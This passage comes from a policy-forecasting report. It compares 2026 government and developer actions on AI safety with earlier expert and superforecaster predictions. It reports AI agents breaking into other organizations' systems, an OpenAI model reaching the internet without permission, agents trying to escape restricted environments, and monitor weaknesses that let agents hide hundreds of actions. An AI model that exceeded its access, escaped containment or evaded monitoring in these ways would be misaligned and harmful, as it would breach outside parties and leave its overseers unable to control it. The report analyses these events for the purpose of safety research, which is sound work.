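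That panel may face difficult decisions. One of Muehlhauser's proposals is to control exports of advanced AI software. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The directive resembles the proposal, but it covered only two models from one company, while Muehlhauser had a general policy in mind. Even if the panel accepted it, the question would require four more proposals to be met.

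The question about an intergovernmental body requires the US and China to join an organization that checks compliance with AI safety standards. They have instead agreed to a dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists aims including sharing good practices for testing advanced models and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. These would be useful, and such talks could lead to a body with real powers, but the talks themselves would not meet the question's requirement.

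Later in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so an international regulator looks unlikely while he is president.

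Finally, no international agreement to pause AI capabilities research exists.

| Question | Position in December 2026 | Group closer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Required testing | Voluntary accord, no federal requirement | Skeptics |
| At least 4 of 12 US policies | One export directive that might count | Skeptics |
| At least 5 of the same 12 | Same | Concerned group, slightly |
| Intergovernmental body | Talks between the US and China | Skeptics, slightly |
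| Six-month pause | No agreement | Skeptics, barely |

*The last column is this report's own judgment. It shows which group gave the lower probability, since none of the five events has clearly happened.*

The testing row is the most informative because the two groups were far apart, with the concerned group at 80% and the skeptics at 10%. Nearly half the time between the forecasts and the end of 2030 has passed. If a testing rule had been equally likely to arrive at any point, the concerned group's forecast implied a 53% chance of having one by now, and the skeptics' forecast implied 5%. The absence of a rule was therefore about twice as likely on the skeptics' view as on the concerned group's. This is evidence for the skeptics, but it isn't strong, since a forecaster who started at 80% and had no other reason to change their mind would still be at about 58% (own calculations). A new president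 will also take office in January 2029, leaving some time for policy to change.

Europe has binding law, though none of these questions counts it. Some forecasters thought a restriction on an AI release might soon come from powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. But the EU has postponed part of the Act. The National Law Review reported that duties for "high-risk" systems will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. One concerned participant in the 2023 study had become less worried because both the EU and the US seemed somewhat likely to adopt useful rules. So far, that expectation looks more accurate for the EU than for the US.

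The skeptics may also be right about American law for the wrong reason. Some of them expected little danger before 2030, but a strong response to any danger that appeared. Something alarming happened in 2026, and the federal government still hadn't required testing by the end of the year. If that continues, their forecasts about laws will have been good, but their expectation of a strong response will look less convincing.

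### How developers responded to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet without permission.

These computer break-ins were warning shots of the kind Carlsmith expected, and they gave developers a reason to increase their safety effort. They are a reasonable test of how companies respond, because the companies had detailed evidence about what their own systems had done. They are arguably too minor to test how governments would respond to mass deaths.

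OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deploying its latest models, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of these models resumed on October 1.

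This was a substantial response for the companies involved, and forecasters who expected developers to ignore every warning were wrong. OpenAI interrupted the development of its most valuable products, though no law required it to. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

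However, OpenAI's two pauses added up to only about 25 days, roughly a seventh of the length of the pause in the 2023 question (own calculation), and they covered different kinds of work. They also applied to only one company, whereas an enforced international agreement would bind its competitors too.

It is harder to say whether the responses worked. The measures OpenAI took in August did not prevent the September incident. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed before training resumed. OpenAI also said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors, which does not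 rule out a route that takes more skill.

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in 2026 and also found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported in October that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

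Most of the repairs OpenAI described were patches, tighter network restrictions and better monitoring. These can keep an agent from escaping, but they don't explain why it tried to escape or make later models less likely to try. Shah's optimism in 2019 depended on researchers fixing the underlying problem instead of its symptoms. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a response to the underlying problem, but it doesn't make the model more reliable.

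The incidents are also relevant to the 2023 question about whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive systems after it misbehaved. The concerned group put the chance at 30% by 2030, and the skeptics put it at 5%. OpenAI's pauses come close to meeting this condition, but switching a system off for eleven days and then using it again may not count as disabling it.

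But in February 2026, a few months before the pauses, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor and Transformer reported. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic did pause something later that year, though someone who judged it only by this change might have predicted otherwise. But the old pledge also covered a much harder situation, in which a company lacks adequate safeguards and might have to stop for months or years while a rival continues. A pause of a few weeks to repair known problems is weak evidence of what a company would do then. The removal of the pledge is stronger evidence, because Anthropic made that decision with this kind of competition in mind.

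How much developers increase their safety effort may therefore depend heavily on how much they must give up to do so. The record of 2026 supports expecting developers to pause briefly and voluntarily after embarrassing failures. It gives much less support for expecting them to stop for as long as a hard problem requires, which is the response that would matter most if alignment proved difficult.

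Governments' responses to future warnings are even less certain. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that he expects deadly mistakes by military AI to recur until a catastrophic one makes everyone reconsider. In November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and asked how many more warnings lawmakers would need.

### What the continuing expert panel expects

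The Forecasting Research Institute now asks about these subjects in repeated surveys. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey on what would enable or block AGI. The ninth survey, held from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included direct questions about government action.

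The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

The June directive on Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because the question requires a restriction on a model's release, and these models had already been released. So a government can take a drastic step over an AI system without changing how the question resolves.

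Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought AI was already dangerous enough to restrict, and pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release. On this view, a low forecast for regulation doesn't imply a low forecast for safety effort, because some of the effort would come from companies.

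Experts in the survey also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if such an event happened, a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031, far below the 50% they gave for a government restriction on an AI release by 2030. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 18% (own calculations from medians).

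Both groups therefore seem to expect at least one government to act before AI causes an event on that scale. That action could reflect growth in safety effort or be a response to less serious warnings. But a single restriction on one model would count as acting, so the 50% is not a forecast of lasting regulation.

None of the main questions in the ninth survey was about spending on safety research, so the survey is a better guide to what forecasters expect governments to do than to whether they expect safety research to keep pace with AI development. The survey also did not ask for the chance of a restriction if a serious AI incident happened first. Answers to that question would directly measure how forecasters expect effort to respond to an incident, and could show whether superforecasters expect a stronger response than experts do.

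### Why more effort need not mean less risk

Risk can rise even when safety effort increases greatly, because the danger can grow at the same time. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Forecasters on both sides of the debate said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

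As an illustration only, suppose that extra safety effort halves both of those risks, but progress turns out to be rapid when everyone had expected it to be slow. The risk would rise from 2% to 5%, even though the extra effort had worked as hoped.

More safety effort can also be a sign of danger, as in the example of Rosa. OpenAI tightened its security because its agents had escaped their restrictions. Counting researchers or laws cannot show whether the extra effort outweighs the danger that prompted it.

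Learning whether safety effort is reducing the risk requires measuring what that effort achieves. For example, METR and Redwood could repeat their review to see whether agents can still hide their actions from OpenAI's monitors. Finding fewer weaknesses in equally thorough tests of equally capable agents would be evidence that the repairs had worked. If the agents had become more capable, even the same number of weaknesses could mean that security had improved, though not by enough to make the agents safer.
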